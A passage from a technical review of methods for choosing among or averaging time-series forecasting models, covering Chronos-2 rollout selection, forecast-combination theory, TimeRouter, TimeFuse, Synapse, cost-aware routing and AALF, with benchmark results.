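Requiring a unanimous vote removes nearly all of the gain. On the longest tasks, a single scorer typically gained more than the four-of-five rule, but its results varied much more, from 0.32% to 1.60% depending on the random starting point. Over all 100 tasks, none of the five scorers alone had a gain clearly different from zero. The two-of-three rule looks best, but Kim and colleagues fixed the four-of-five rule before the test, when a forecaster could not have known that a looser rule would do better.

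The selector also needs past data from the task it will be used on. When Kim and colleagues tested scorers on tasks they had not been trained on, the gain on the longest horizons disappeared (−0.01%). Needing this data removes one of the main advantages of a pretrained model, its ability to forecast a new series immediately.

The gains are for point forecasts only. Chronos-2 also predicts quantiles, the values that the outcome should stay below with given probabilities. With the selector, these forecasts got worse on 35 tasks and better on 14, although the average change was small and not significant. This is possibly because the system feeds back a single path, which the model then treats as observed data. The model in *t₀* feeds back five paths, one for each quantile it predicts, to carry the uncertainty into the next chunk, but this takes more computation.

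### A hundredfold cost on long horizons

The system has to run every candidate before the scorers can vote, even if it then keeps the one-call forecast. On the 66 tasks where there was a choice, this made forecasting 13.7 times slower on average. On the 19 longest tasks, it was about 104 times slower, with a median of 18 seconds per forecast date on one graphics card. The scorers took less than 2% of the time.

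The candidates for one length don't depend on each other, so the model could process them together. With 11 blocks, this would reduce successive calls from 66 to 11, but not the total computation. A forecaster could also skip the search on short horizons, where it gained almost nothing. The scorer that uses only the one-call forecast could choose without running the alternatives, and it still gained 0.21% on the longest tasks.

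Changing the model can bring a much larger improvement. In the results that *t₀* lists for GIFT-Eval, another forecasting benchmark, the newer pretrained model TimesFM-3.0 has 4% lower error than Chronos-2. TimesFM-3.0 is nearly three times as large, but the extra compute it needs should be far less than a search with dozens of calls would use.

### Why the gain is smaller than DyStrat's

DyStrat's squared error was 11% lower than that of its best fixed strategy. This gain looks larger than the one with Chronos-2 partly because the Chronos-2 gain was measured in MASE, which is based on absolute errors. DyStrat's mean absolute error was only 4 to 6% lower, but that is still many times the gain with Chronos-2.

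Kim and colleagues attribute the small gain to the third of tasks that offer no choice and to the cautious voting rule, but neither explains much of it. Excluding those tasks raises the gain only from 0.20% to 0.31%. Without the vote, a typical scorer gained 1.19% on the longest tasks, compared with the oracle's 9.13%. Some of the oracle's gain is luck that no selector could predict, but the experiments don't show how much.

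More likely, the one-call forecast is already hard to improve. Ansari and colleagues varied the number of blocks that Chronos-2 had to predict during training, and raised the maximum in a second stage so that it could forecast long horizons directly. Splitting the forecast therefore replaces a task the model was trained on with one in which its own errors become part of the input. The chunks it feeds back also add no information, because it computed them from the same window. If the one-call forecast were the best possible given that window, no other rollout could have a lower conditional risk. Other rollouts can help only by correcting flaws in how the model uses the window.

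Experiments with another model support this. *FlexCast* (Shen, Gong et al., 2026) trains a model to fill in gaps of varying length and compares several ways of using it to forecast up to 720 steps. Feeding its forecasts back in chunks of 96 or 192 steps usually raised the squared error. A version trained to predict only the next block, and used recursively as intended, did worse on every dataset than one trained to predict longer stretches at once. Repeated calls sometimes helped when the model fixed its most certain predictions first, wherever they fell in the horizon. Three such rounds reduced the error on one dataset by 4.7% at 720 steps, but in most other cases the error stayed close to that of a single call.

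DyStrat could also gain by avoiding bad candidates, because the networks that Green and colleagues trained separately varied widely in quality. The Chronos-2 rollouts all share the same weights and probably many of the same weaknesses, so the differences between them may be smaller and harder to predict. Smaller headroom can't fully explain the smaller gain here, because DyStrat recovered 45 to 94% of its headroom on six datasets, compared with 6 to 8% here. DyStrat's noise-free series and possible overlap between its training and test windows may account for some of that difference.

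Neither study tested these explanations directly, so they remain interpretations. The results with Moirai suggest that a weaker model does not necessarily gain more. Moirai is older and smaller than Chronos-2, but its gain was about the same over all 100 tasks and less than half as large on the longest horizons. However, Moirai can also forecast the whole horizon in one call. A more direct test would apply the same selector to two versions of one network, one trained to predict a single block and the other the whole horizon.

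## Picking one pretrained model or averaging several

The rollouts in the previous section all came from one network, and averaging them raised the error. Separate pretrained models differ in design and training data, so their errors are less alike and averaging their forecasts can help more. To justify its use, a selector for a pool of such models therefore has to beat both the best single model and the plain average of the pool.

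### When the average wins

If the outcome lies outside the range between two forecasts of the same value, both errors have the same sign, and the average is always worse than the closer forecast. If the outcome lies between them, the errors partly cancel, and the average beats both forecasts as long as the larger error is less than three times the smaller. For example, with errors of −2 and 5 the average is off by 1.5 and beats both forecasts, but with errors of −2 and 8 it is off by 3, which is worse than the closer forecast.

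Over many windows, the result depends on how strongly the errors correlate. Suppose neither model is biased, the better one has a typical (root mean squared) error of 1, the other has a typical error of *s*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The expected squared error of the plain average is

(1 + s² + 2ρs) ÷ 4

The equal-weight average has a squared error below 1, the better model's squared error, when *s*² + 2ρ*s* < 3. Unequal weights can do better than equal ones, but the best weight on the worse model falls to zero once *s* reaches 1/ρ.

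| Correlation of errors | Equal weights beat the better model if *s* is below | Any weight on the worse model hurts if *s* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Picking one model therefore beats averaging when the models' errors usually have the same sign and one model is clearly better. If this holds only on some windows, a selector can still benefit, but it has to recognise the better model on those windows. Suppose one model misses by 2 and the other by 6 in the same direction. Their average misses by 4, for a squared error of 16. A selector that picks the better model with probability *p* has an expected squared error of 36 − 32*p*, so it beats the average only if it is right more than 62.5% of the time.

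### Why equal weights are hard to improve on

Forecasters have found for decades that weights estimated from past errors often do worse than equal ones, even though it seems that a better model should get more weight. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, and the usual explanation is error in estimating the weights.

Because the weights for *K* models add up to one, the forecaster has to estimate only *K* − 1 of them. Estimating the best weights by ordinary regression on *n* independent windows raises the expected squared error by about (*K* − 1)/*n* of its lowest possible value. Suppose two models have typical errors of 1 and 1.1, with a correlation of 0.5. The best weights are 0.59 and 0.41, but their squared error is only 1.2% lower than with equal weights. Estimated weights therefore beat equal weights on average only with more than 80 independent windows, and overlapping windows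 provide much less information. If the second model's typical error is 1.2, the best weights have a squared error 4% lower than equal weights, and about two dozen independent windows are enough. Weights that vary with the window need even more data because they have many more coefficients to estimate.

Equal weights do badly when the pool contains bad models, but a forecaster can drop those models without estimating exact weights. In the tests of arbitrated ensembles, dropping them did almost as well as the full trained system on most series.

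### TimeRouter

TimeRouter (Ning and colleagues, June 2026) combines picking and averaging. It uses a pool of four pretrained models: Chronos-2, FlowState, PatchTST-FM and Sundial. It makes each forecast in five steps.

1. Run all four models on the window. Also run them from an earlier cutoff, so that the latest known values serve as a small test.
2. Compute 305 features. Of these, 31 describe the series and the task, 128 are the past values resampled to a fixed length, 18 record the models' results on the small test, and 128 are the four forecasts, shortened to 32 values each.
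3. Give the features to four classifiers, one per model. Each is a set of boosted decision trees that estimates the chance that its model is the best of the four. Rescale the four scores so that they add up to one.
4. Compute the margin between the two highest scores. Also compute the disagreement, which is the standard deviation of the four forecasts, averaged over the horizon and divided by the scale of the series.
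5. If the margin is at least 0.12 and the disagreement at least 0.02, use the model with the highest score. Otherwise, average all four forecasts, with weights inversely proportional to the errors on the small test.

For example, scores of 0.42, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.13 have a margin of 0.17, so the system picks the first model if the forecasts differ enough. Scores of 0.34, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.16 have a margin of only 0.06, so it averages the models' forecasts. If the errors on the small test were 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, the weights in that average are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2.

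The margin threshold probably matters more than the disagreement threshold. When the forecasts nearly coincide, picking and averaging give almost the same result, so the disagreement threshold can't change the error much. When the forecasts differ widely, a correct pick gains more, but so does averaging, because it benefits from the spread. Disagreement therefore indicates how much the choice could affect the error, but not which option is better. That decision has to depend on the margin, much as it depended on agreement between scorers for the Chronos-2 rollouts.

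#### Results

Ning and colleagues tested TimeRouter on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 tasks that Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) introduced to compare pretrained models. The score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of a method's MASE divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast, so lower is better. TimeRouter scored 0.6765, which is 3.1% lower than the 0.6978 of Chronos-2, the best single model in the comparison. TSOrchestra, which uses a language model to help set weights, scored 0.6768, a negligible difference from TimeRouter. Replacing TimeRouter's classifiers with another implementation of boosted trees also changed its score by 0.0003, while replacing them with logistic regression raised it to 0.6836.

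In a test without the thresholds, the system always picked the model with the highest score. Its forecasts scored about 0.6778 (lower is better), still 2.9% below Chronos-2, so picking alone achieved nearly all of the gain over the best single model. The thresholds lowered the forecast score by 0.0090 on long-horizon tasks and 0.0014 on medium ones, but raised it by 0.0014 on short ones. So where the system averaged models instead of picking one, averaging did better at long horizons and slightly worse at short ones.

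This is the paper's only direct comparison of picking and averaging, and it covers only the windows where the thresholds ruled out picking one model. Ning and colleagues don't report the score of always averaging the four models, with either equal weights or the fallback's weights. That score could be worse than 0.6778, but if it were better than 0.6765, the classifiers would be unnecessary.

It is also unclear how much TimeRouter gains from choosing a model for each window. Its training data come from about 93 tasks in the benchmark's training split, and its features include the frequency, horizon and length of the series, which together can largely identify the task. The classifiers may have learned mainly which model suits each task. Testing the four models on the same training data and keeping the best one for each task could achieve the same thing, but the paper doesn't include this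 baseline.

Ning and colleagues dropped every training window on which even the best model had a MASE above 1, because they expected little gain from selection there. This may have hurt the system's performance. Such windows still occur in use, where nobody can identify them in advance. The models may also differ by large amounts on these windows, so a good choice could matter most there.

#### Which models the pool needs

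The table shows each model's score alone and TimeRouter's score without that model.

| Model | Alone | TimeRouter without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.6978 | 0.6876 |
| PatchTST-FM | 0.7069 | 0.6814 |
| FlowState | 0.7262 | 0.6807 |
| Sundial | 0.7502 | 0.6834 |

Removing Chronos-2 did the most harm, though the other three together still beat Chronos-2 alone. Sundial is by far the weakest model, yet removing it did more harm than removing PatchTST-FM or FlowState. The best pair was Chronos-2 with Sundial, at 0.6847. Each of the six possible pairs beat its better member by 1.3 to 2.5%.

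A weak model can improve a selector if it does best on windows the selector can recognise. It can also improve an average if its errors differ from those of the other models. The results fit both explanations, and the missing averages would also help tell them apart.

### TimeFuse

*Breaking Silos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents TimeFuse, a system that gives every model a weight based on the input window and never picks just one. Its pool consists of 13 neural networks trained separately on each dataset, so the results may not carry over to pretrained models.

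TimeFuse summarises each window in 24 features, written φ(x). They describe the distribution of the values, their behaviour over time, the strength of different frequencies, and the relations between variables. A single linear layer Θ turns the features into one score per model, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

w(x) = softmax(Θφ(x))

forecast = Σₖ wₖ(x) fₖ

Θ has 24 × 13 = 312 coefficients. Liu and colleagues found that more complex networks did no better and that 24 features worked as well as a standard set of 165.

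TimeFuse is trained to minimise the error of the weighted average of the models' forecasts. This error is measured with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones. Unlike FFORMA's training loss, it is lower when the models' errors cancel out in the average, so TimeFuse can learn which models complement each other.

The layer learns from validation data that the 13 networks were not fitted to. Liu and colleagues train it on several datasets together and repeat windows from the smaller ones so that the largest doesn't dominate.

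The table compares the average errors of TimeFuse and several fixed combinations, at a horizon of 96 steps for the first group of datasets and 24 steps for the other two.

| Method | Seven datasets, squared error | Road traffic flow, absolute error | Electricity prices, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble built one model at a time | 0.265 | 22.71 | 0.313 |
| Average of models chosen by validation | 0.263 | 22.29 | 0.312 |
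| TimeFuse | 0.257 | 21.60 | 0.301 |

TimeFuse's errors were 2 to 4% lower than those of the better fixed combination. On the first seven datasets, the best single network for each dataset had an average error of 0.263, the same as the fixed average, while TimeFuse's was 2.4% lower. Liu and colleagues also averaged the *k* networks that did best on the validation data, for different values of *k*. TimeFuse beat these averages on every long-horizon dataset. The best *k* ranged from two on the traffic data to ten on ETTh1, so a forecaster would have had to choose it well.

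The TimeFuse comparison is better evidence for adapting to the window than TimeRouter provides, because it includes averages from the same pool. But TimeFuse's advantage may come from having better weights rather than from changing them for each window. It learns precise weights by minimising the combined error, whereas the fixed combinations use plain averages or add models one at a time. Testing a version of TimeFuse with the same training but constant weights would separate the two effects. In the earlier experiment with 80 candidates from one model, fixed learned weights beat both the plain average and the weights that varied.

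The learned rule also worked on new data. Liu and colleagues held out each of the seven datasets in turn, trained the layer on the other six, and tested it on the one held out. It still beat the best single network on six of the seven, though its average gain fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. However, the held-out data was often similar to the training data, because four of the datasets record electricity transformers in two Chinese counties. By comparison, the selector for Chronos-2 rollouts lost its gain on the longest horizons when it had not trained on the task.

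Some networks did well on the validation data but behaved differently on the test data. Liu and colleagues report that removing them from the pool sometimes improved the results. The layer cannot detect such networks because it learns each network's strengths only from the validation period.

### Synapse

Synapse changes the weights at every future step. A forecaster can't measure the models' errors on those steps, so Das and colleagues use the system's own forecast in place of the outcome. They score the models with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted distribution with the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

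1. Compute each model's average CRPS over a recent stretch of known values.
2. Weight the models in inverse proportion to these scores.
3. For the next step, draw 1,500 samples from the models' predicted distributions, in proportion to the weights. The quantiles of the pooled samples are the forecast.
4. Treat the median of the samples as the outcome. Add it to the recent stretch and drop the oldest value.
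5. Recompute the scores and weights, and continue until the end of the horizon.

The stand-in outcome contains no new information about the future, because the system computes it from the models' forecasts and past errors. Using this outcome can only move weight towards models that agree with the combined forecast.

Suppose three models each have an average error of 5 over the last four values. Models A and B then forecast 100 for every future step, while model C forecasts 110, and C is right. The weights start out equal, so the combined median is 100. The system measures errors against this median, recording 0 for A and B and 10 for C. C's weight falls from 33% on the first step to 23%, 14% and 7% on the next three. If the system had measured errors against the true outcomes, C's weight would have risen instead.

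Das and colleagues acknowledge that this loop may favour consensus over a correct outlier. They ranked the six models by how close each one's forecast was to the group's median. The closest model was the most accurate on only 11% of steps, and the furthest was the most accurate on 26%. Chance would give 17% for each.

These figures don't mean that outlying forecasts should get more weight. When the outcome lies above or below all six forecasts, one of the outermost forecasts is the closest, even if only by luck. Much as with top-1 accuracy in general, a model near the middle can have a low average error even if it is rarely the best.

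Das and colleagues do report averages of the same pool. The table gives scores on GIFT-Eval, again relative to a seasonal naive forecast.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Mean of the six models | 0.771 |
| Median of the six models | 0.762 |
| Pooled samples, equal weights | 0.738 |
| Best single model (Moirai 2) | 0.728 |
| Synapse | 0.719 |

Synapse beat the mean and the median by 6 to 7%, but these were weak baselines because three of the six models in the pool are older versions of Moirai. Those models score between 0.875 and 0.946 alone, and a plain average gives them half the weight. Synapse beat Moirai 2 by 1.2%. It was slightly worse than Moirai 2 on short horizons (0.700 against 0.695) but 3.7% better than the best single model on long ones. As with TimeRouter's fallback, combining forecasts helped most at long horizons.

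Pooling the samples improved on the median even with equal weights. An uncertain model predicts a wide distribution with few samples near the centre, so pooling reduces its influence on the median without estimating any weights.

Das and colleagues attribute the remaining improvement, from 0.738 to 0.719, to the changing weights. But the equal-weight version also doesn't use the models' past errors, so some or all of the improvement could come from the initial weights, which use real outcomes. A fairer test would keep these initial weights fixed over the whole horizon. Without that test, there is no evidence that the feedback loop helps. The improvement was also uneven. The score fell from 0.737 to 0.690 on web and cloud data, but changed by no more than 0.002 on sales and nature data.

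### Matching models to series

TimeRouter, TimeFuse and Synapse must run every model in the pool. *One-Embedding-Fits-All* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with ZooCast, which chooses from a pool of 13 pretrained models. For each model, ZooCast finds series on which that model did better than the others. A small network turns each series into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and the average of these embeddings represents the model. ZooCast then embeds the new series, finds the three or five models with the most similar embeddings, and averages their forecasts. If the data have several variables, ZooCast selects three models for each variable and counts each selection as a vote.

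On GIFT-Eval, the five-model version of ZooCast had a symmetric percentage error of 0.431. This measure divides each miss by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. ZooCast's error was 3% lower than the 0.445 from averaging all 13 models, but slightly higher than the 0.430 from Sundial, the best single model. ZooCast was more consistently near the top, with an average rank across the tasks of 3.2, compared with 4.8 for Sundial and 5.1 for the full average.

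Part of the gain over the full average probably comes from leaving out weak models. Three of the 13 are versions of VisionTS, whose errors are around 0.51. Comparing against a fixed average of the five models that are best overall would show whether matching models to each series adds anything. Matching can also increase the error. Shi and colleagues adapted an existing selection method called LogME to choose five models on 32 single-variable tasks. The average of those five had an error of 0.369, compared with 0.364 for the average of all 13 and 0.353 for the average of ZooCast's five.

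### Language models as selectors

Several systems use a language model to make the choice. *Conversational Time Series Foundation Models* (Cao, Gee and colleagues, 2025) describes one called TSOrchestra. A numerical optimiser first finds the weights for averaging the forecasting models that would have given the lowest error on past data. The language model, which doesn't forecast, examines these weights, the models' past results and a description of the dataset. It can accept the weights or have the optimiser try again with a different measure of error. The system then uses the weights in which the language model has the most confidence.

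Cao and colleagues first train the language model on examples of such decisions, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for accuracy on held-out data and for explanations that match the measured effects of trend and seasonality. The model is practically tied with TimeRouter in accuracy, but it has the advantage of giving reasons in words, which TimeRouter's trees do not.

MoiraiAgent, from Salesforce AI Research, uses a 3-billion-parameter language model to pick one pretrained forecasting model for each series. Ning and colleagues list its GIFT-Eval score as 0.6887, between the scores of TimeRouter and Chronos-2 used alone. They measured that MoiraiAgent takes 0.47 seconds per series to choose a model, compared with 0.01 seconds for TimeRouter, excluding forecasting time.

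TimeCopilot also has a language-model agent that analyses a series, tests candidate models and explains its choice. But Garza and Rosillo (2025), in *TimeCopilot*, benchmark the median of three pretrained models, Chronos-2, TimesFM and TiRex, so their result does not measure how well the agent chooses. They report the best overall performance among the reproducible methods they compared. Ning and colleagues list TimeCopilot's score as 0.7051, which is worse than Chronos-2 alone, but that score may belong to an earlier version with different models.

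Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TimeSeriesScientist*, let a language model use the validation results to choose among the best single model, an average weighted by performance, and a combination that limits the effect of outliers. Across eight datasets, the system's error was on average 10.4% lower than statistical baselines' error. Its language models also clean the data and choose the candidate models, so the reduction reflects much more than the final choice.

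According to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), it is still an open question when several rounds of such decisions beat simpler selection or averaging, especially with limited computation.

### A fixed blend in first place

TimeRouter led GIFT-Eval only briefly. In July 2026, a system from the company Racine.ai took first place by average rank, both for point forecasts and for predicted distributions. According to *RacineCast-1*, the company's description of the system, it averages four pretrained models with the same weights on every window and has no selector. The weights are 0.55 and 0.20 for two versions of Toto 2.0, 0.20 for TiRex-2 and 0.05 for Chronos-2, and the company fixed them before testing. A stronger version, *RacineCast-1-NC*, adds small weights for FlowState and PatchTST-FM.

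The blend's result shows that a system can lead the benchmark without adapting to each window. It doesn't show that fixed weights beat selection, because the blend relies mostly on models that TimeRouter didn't have. A fair comparison would run TimeRouter on the blend's four models, or the blend's method on TimeRouter's four. New models also change the results quickly. TimesFM-3.0 alone beats Chronos-2 by more than TimeRouter did by choosing among four older models.

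## Using a costly or opaque model only where it is needed

The selectors in the earlier sections aim only for the lowest error, but some forecasters also care about computation and interpretability. A company with millions of series may not want to run a large pretrained model on all of them, and a hospital may prefer a formula that its staff can check over a neural network. A selector is useful to them if it keeps the accuracy while using the large or opaque model less often.

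### A price on each use

Let R₀(x) be the conditional risk of the simple model and R₁(x) that of the costly one. Let λ be the price of using the costly model once, in the same units as the loss. The selector sets r(x) = 1 to use the costly model and r(x) = 0 to use the simple one. Its expected loss plus price is

E[(1 − r(x)) R₀(x) + r(x)(R₁(x) + λ)] = E[R₀(x)] + E[r(x)(λ − G(x))]

where G(x) = R₀(x) − R₁(x) is the gain from the costly model. The selector can change only the last term, which is smallest when r(x) = 1 exactly where G(x) > λ. The forecaster should therefore use the costly model only where its predicted gain exceeds the price. A wrong decision adds |G(x) − λ|, so mistakes on windows where the gain is close to the price do little harm.

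Suppose a pretrained model lowers a bakery's expected error by 5 loaves in holiday weeks and by 0.5 in ordinary weeks, but raises it by 1 after a disruption. If running the model once costs as much as the bakery loses from an error of one loaf, the bakery should run it only in holiday weeks. If the model were free, the bakery should also run it in ordinary weeks, but not after a disruption.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this rule for classifiers, where the gain is the difference between the two models' probabilities of a correct answer. They also show that, under mild conditions, limiting the share of calls to the costly model is equivalent to setting some penalty per call. A forecaster who can run the pretrained model on only 10% of windows should therefore use it on those with the largest predicted gains. For numerical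 predictions, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral*, use the same objective with several models, each with its own base cost.

A common shortcut is a cascade, which runs the model that needs less compute first and calls the larger one when the first is unsure. This can waste compute, because Jitkrittum and colleagues show that one model's low confidence doesn't mean another will do better. Before a storm, for instance, both models may be equally unsure.

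### The Complexity Router's four features

The system in *The Complexity Router*, by Soni, Guduguntla and Das, chooses before any forecasting model runs. It computes four features from a series' history y₁, …, yₙ, with mean μ, standard deviation σ and season length *S*:

- Spectral entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the series' power at frequency *k*. It is high when the power is spread over many frequencies.
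- The coefficient of variation, σ ÷ max(|μ|, 0.00001).
- Seasonal autocorrelation, the correlation between yₜ and yₜ₋ₛ.
- Trend strength, the share of the variance that a straight line through the series explains.

Soni and colleagues use some of the series for calibration, to choose the best pretrained model and the best specialist, a smaller model trained on the dataset. For the daily series of the M4 competition, they chose Chronos, a predecessor of Chronos-2, as the pretrained model and DLinear, a linear model, as the specialist.

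The vote rule sends a series to Chronos if it has at least *k* votes, one for each feature that meets its threshold. To set a threshold, Soni and colleagues sort the calibration series by the feature, divide them into ten equal groups, and use the first group in which Chronos beats DLinear on more than 60% of series. On M4, a series earns one vote each for a spectral entropy of at least 0.398, a coefficient of variation of at least 0.407, and a seasonal autocorrelation of at least 0.994. The fourth vote was meant for series with a weak trend, but Chronos never reached 60% on those, so no series can earn it. In 98 of 100 random splits, *k* = 1 worked best on the calibration data.

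The alternative is a logistic regression that uses the same features to estimate the probability that Chronos will win. It sends a series to Chronos if that probability is at least 0.5. Both methods learn how often Chronos wins but not by how much, even though the price rule depends on the size of the gain.

The entropy vote and the coefficient of variation vote largely duplicate each other. The entropy formula, as printed, doesn't subtract the mean from the series. In a series with a coefficient of variation of 0.407, the mean then accounts for over 90% of the power, so the entropy mostly reflects how much the series varies relative to its mean, which is what the coefficient of variation measures. Each vote goes to 24% of the series, and the published shares imply that at least two thirds of those series get both.

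### Results on M4 Daily

The data contain 4,227 series, 1,690 for calibration and 2,537 for testing. Each series has only one forecast origin, with a 14-day horizon, so the model is chosen once per series. In regular use, the choice would probably change little from week to week, because the features summarise the whole history and one more week barely changes them.

The table gives the results for the main split. The fourth column adds a penalty of 0.1 MASE for each use of Chronos, a value chosen here for illustration. The last column gives the share of the 100 additional splits in which the method did better than using the pretrained model for every series.

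| Method | Sent to Chronos | MASE | MASE plus price | Splits won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always DLinear | 0% | 1.233 | 1.233 | 0% |
| Always Chronos | 100% | 1.206 | 1.306 | – |
| Random assignment | 31.6% | 1.225 | 1.257 | – |
| At least one vote | 31.6% | 1.179 | 1.211 | 100% |
| At least two votes | 23.9% | 1.195 | 1.219 | 63% |
| Three votes | 11.9% | 1.200 | 1.212 | 25% |
| Seasonal autocorrelation alone | 19.1% | 1.183 | 1.202 | 97% |
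| Logistic regression, cutoff 0.5 | 51.6% | 1.172 | 1.224 | 100% |
| Logistic regression, 31.6% share | 31.6% | 1.179 | 1.211 | 100% |
| Hindsight oracle, 31.6% share | 31.6% | 1.072 | 1.104 | – |

The one-vote rule had a 2% lower error than always using Chronos and made less than a third as many calls. This was possible because Chronos was the better model on only 50.3% of the series. The averages imply that, compared with DLinear, Chronos lowered the MASE by about 0.17 on the series the rule sent to it and would have raised it by about 0.04 on the rest. The rule therefore beats always using Chronos even with no penalty for calls, and beats always using DLinear as long as the penalty per call is less than 0.17 MASE. It recovered 18% of the headroom relative to an oracle that could choose how many series to send to Chronos.

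Stricter voting worked less well. Requiring two votes gave almost the same result as using spectral entropy alone (both had a MASE of 1.195), probably because the second vote often repeats the first. The share of series sent to the pretrained model also varied widely with the calibration data, from 5% to 44% across the middle 90% of splits. Requiring three votes was worse, on average over the splits, than always using the pretrained model. Seasonal autocorrelation alone did nearly as well as the one-vote rule with far fewer calls. At a price of 0.1, it has the lowest total in the table apart from the oracle's.

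The 100 splits reuse the same series, forecast dates and trained models, so winning all of them shows only that the result doesn't depend on which series were used for calibration. On road traffic data, retraining DLinear changed its MASE by about 0.05, more than the 0.027 gap between Chronos and DLinear on M4.

*The Complexity Router* also measures how much choosing models with hindsight can distort a comparison. Suppose an evaluation uses whichever of two pretrained models turned out to be more accurate on each series, and reports the result as the performance of pretrained models. On the M4 test series, this lowers their MASE from 1.206 to 1.065. Their apparent lead over DLinear grows sixfold, from 0.027 to 0.168, although nobody could have made those choices in advance.

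On a mixture of M4 and road traffic series, the logistic regression had a lower error than the vote rule in 93% of splits, with the same number of calls. Part of this advantage may come from telling the two datasets apart, since the pretrained model is much better on the traffic data. A forecaster who already knows where each series comes from doesn't need a selector for that.

### When the saving covers the router's cost

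Computing the features also takes time. Let *C* be the cost of one pretrained forecast, ε the cost of the features, and α the share of series sent to the pretrained model, with one DLinear forecast as the unit of cost. The router costs αC + (1 − α) + ε per series, so it is cheaper than always using the pretrained model if

C > 1 + ε ÷ (1 − α)

Computing the features takes about 0.9 milliseconds and a DLinear forecast takes 0.13, so ε is about 7. With α = 0.31, the break-even ratio is 1 + 7/0.69, or about 11. If the pretrained model takes 10 times as long as DLinear, the router takes 7% more time than running the pretrained model on every series. At a ratio of 100, the router takes 61% less time, and at 1,000 it takes 68% less.

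The measured ratio was far above 11. TimesFM 2.5, the faster of the two pretrained models, forecast 3.5 series a second, and DLinear forecast 7,870. But they ran on different hardware, and TimesFM may have processed one series at a time. Processing many together would lower the ratio. Always using DLinear still takes the least computing time. At a ratio of 1,000, the router takes as much computing time per series as about 320 DLinear forecasts and reduces MASE by 0.054.

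Other simple models can take longer to run than a pretrained model, in which case using them saves no time. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports that an automatic search for the best ARIMA model took a median of 54 times as long per series as a pretrained forecast. The factor was 5 on weekly series but 2,689 on hourly weather data, because the search slows down with longer series and longer seasonal cycles. The search was also less accurate than the best pretrained model in all seven groups of data where it finished. On energy data, *FETS Benchmark* (2026) found that Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 produced forecasts faster than boosted trees and random forests.

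### Whether cheap features predict the gain

The Complexity Router needs features that are quick to compute and still predict where the pretrained model helps. Evidence from other data is mixed. *Spectral Predictability as a Fast Reliability Indicator for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the published errors of 51 models on 28 datasets. Pretrained models had their largest advantage, 20 to 60%, on datasets with low spectral entropy, and almost none where entropy was high. The router seems to do the opposite, sending series with high entropy to the pretrained model, but the two entropy measures capture different things because Wang and colleagues subtract the mean first. They also compare whole datasets, whereas the router compares series within one dataset.

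Tan Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, asked how much training data classical methods need to match the best pretrained model. On 16 of 30 datasets, the classical methods did not match that model with any amount of data tested. On six they needed at most 5% of the data, and on eight they needed at least 20%. A random forest trained to predict these three outcomes from the length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation of the data was right on 40% of datasets, while always guessing the most common outcome would have been right on 53%. Thirty datasets are very few to learn from, but Tan Jerome and Simon conclude that in most cases a forecaster should run a small trial instead of relying on such features.

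A forecaster can also save computation by running only part of a pretrained model. Bourgeat (2026), in *How Much Computation Does Every Forecast Need?*, skipped some blocks of layers in two models without retraining them. Running Chronos-Bolt with 7 of its 11 optional blocks made it 11% faster. Its average error across four datasets hardly changed, although its error rose 14% on road traffic and fell 22% on weather.

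Bourgeat then compared five equal-sized sets of blocks. An oracle that picked the best set for each window had an error 3 to 22% lower than the best fixed set, depending on the model and dataset. Simple features of the window made the choice worse. A selector that used Chronos-Bolt's hidden states after the fifth block recovered about 30% of the oracle's gain, but on datasets missing from its training data it usually increased the error. The selector also has to run part of the model before choosing what to skip.

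### AALF: a price on opacity

Training can also penalize the use of a model that is hard to interpret. *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (Ismail, Arik and colleagues, 2022) adds to the training loss a penalty proportional to how much the system relies on a neural network instead of simpler models. Raising the penalty sends fewer cases to the network. On a retail task, about 40% of cases could go to interpretable models without loss of accuracy.

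Jakobs and Liebig (2024), in *AALF*, set a minimum share instead of a price. The name stands for "almost always linear forecasting". Their method chooses between a linear model *f*, which forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of recent ones, and a neural network *g*. On past windows, it computes how much larger the linear model's squared error was:

ℓ(t) = (f(xₜ) − yₜ)² − (g(xₜ) − yₜ)²

The user requires the linear model on at least *B* of *T* windows, or a share *p* = B/T. To find the best choices in hindsight, the method sorts the windows by ℓ(t) and uses the linear model wherever it did at least as well as the network. If that gives fewer than *B* windows, it adds the windows where the linear model was worse by the smallest amounts. Suppose ℓ(t) on six windows is −3, −1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 6, and *B* is 4. The linear model gets the first four windows, and the network gets the last two.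 The network makes only a third of the forecasts but provides 8 of the possible 9.5 in gain. Using the network only where its advantage exceeds 1, the largest advantage that the method gives up, would produce the same choices.

A classifier learns to predict these choices from validation data that neither model was fitted to. Its inputs include both models' forecasts and their latest errors. When *p* is high, few training examples are labeled for the network, so Jakobs and Liebig repeat some of them to keep the classifier from always choosing the linear model. The classifier matches *p* only approximately, and in most experiments it used the linear model more often than required.

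Jakobs and Liebig show that using the network on a small share of windows, chosen with hindsight, removes much of the linear model's error. This would happen even if nobody could predict which model would do better. If ℓ(t) were normally distributed noise around zero, the 10% of windows where the network beat the linear model by the most would still contain 44% of an unrestricted oracle's gain. The method should therefore be judged by the results of its classifier, which chooses without hindsight.

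The tests used one-step-ahead forecasts of 3,571 series from six datasets. The table gives the root mean squared errors of the linear model and of the best of three neural networks.

| Dataset | Series | Linear model | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian electricity demand | 5 | 0.086 | 0.063 |
| NN5, banking | 111 | 0.735 | 0.685 |
| Weather | 2,997 | 0.673 | 0.665 |
| Pedestrian counts | 66 | 0.287 | 0.232 |
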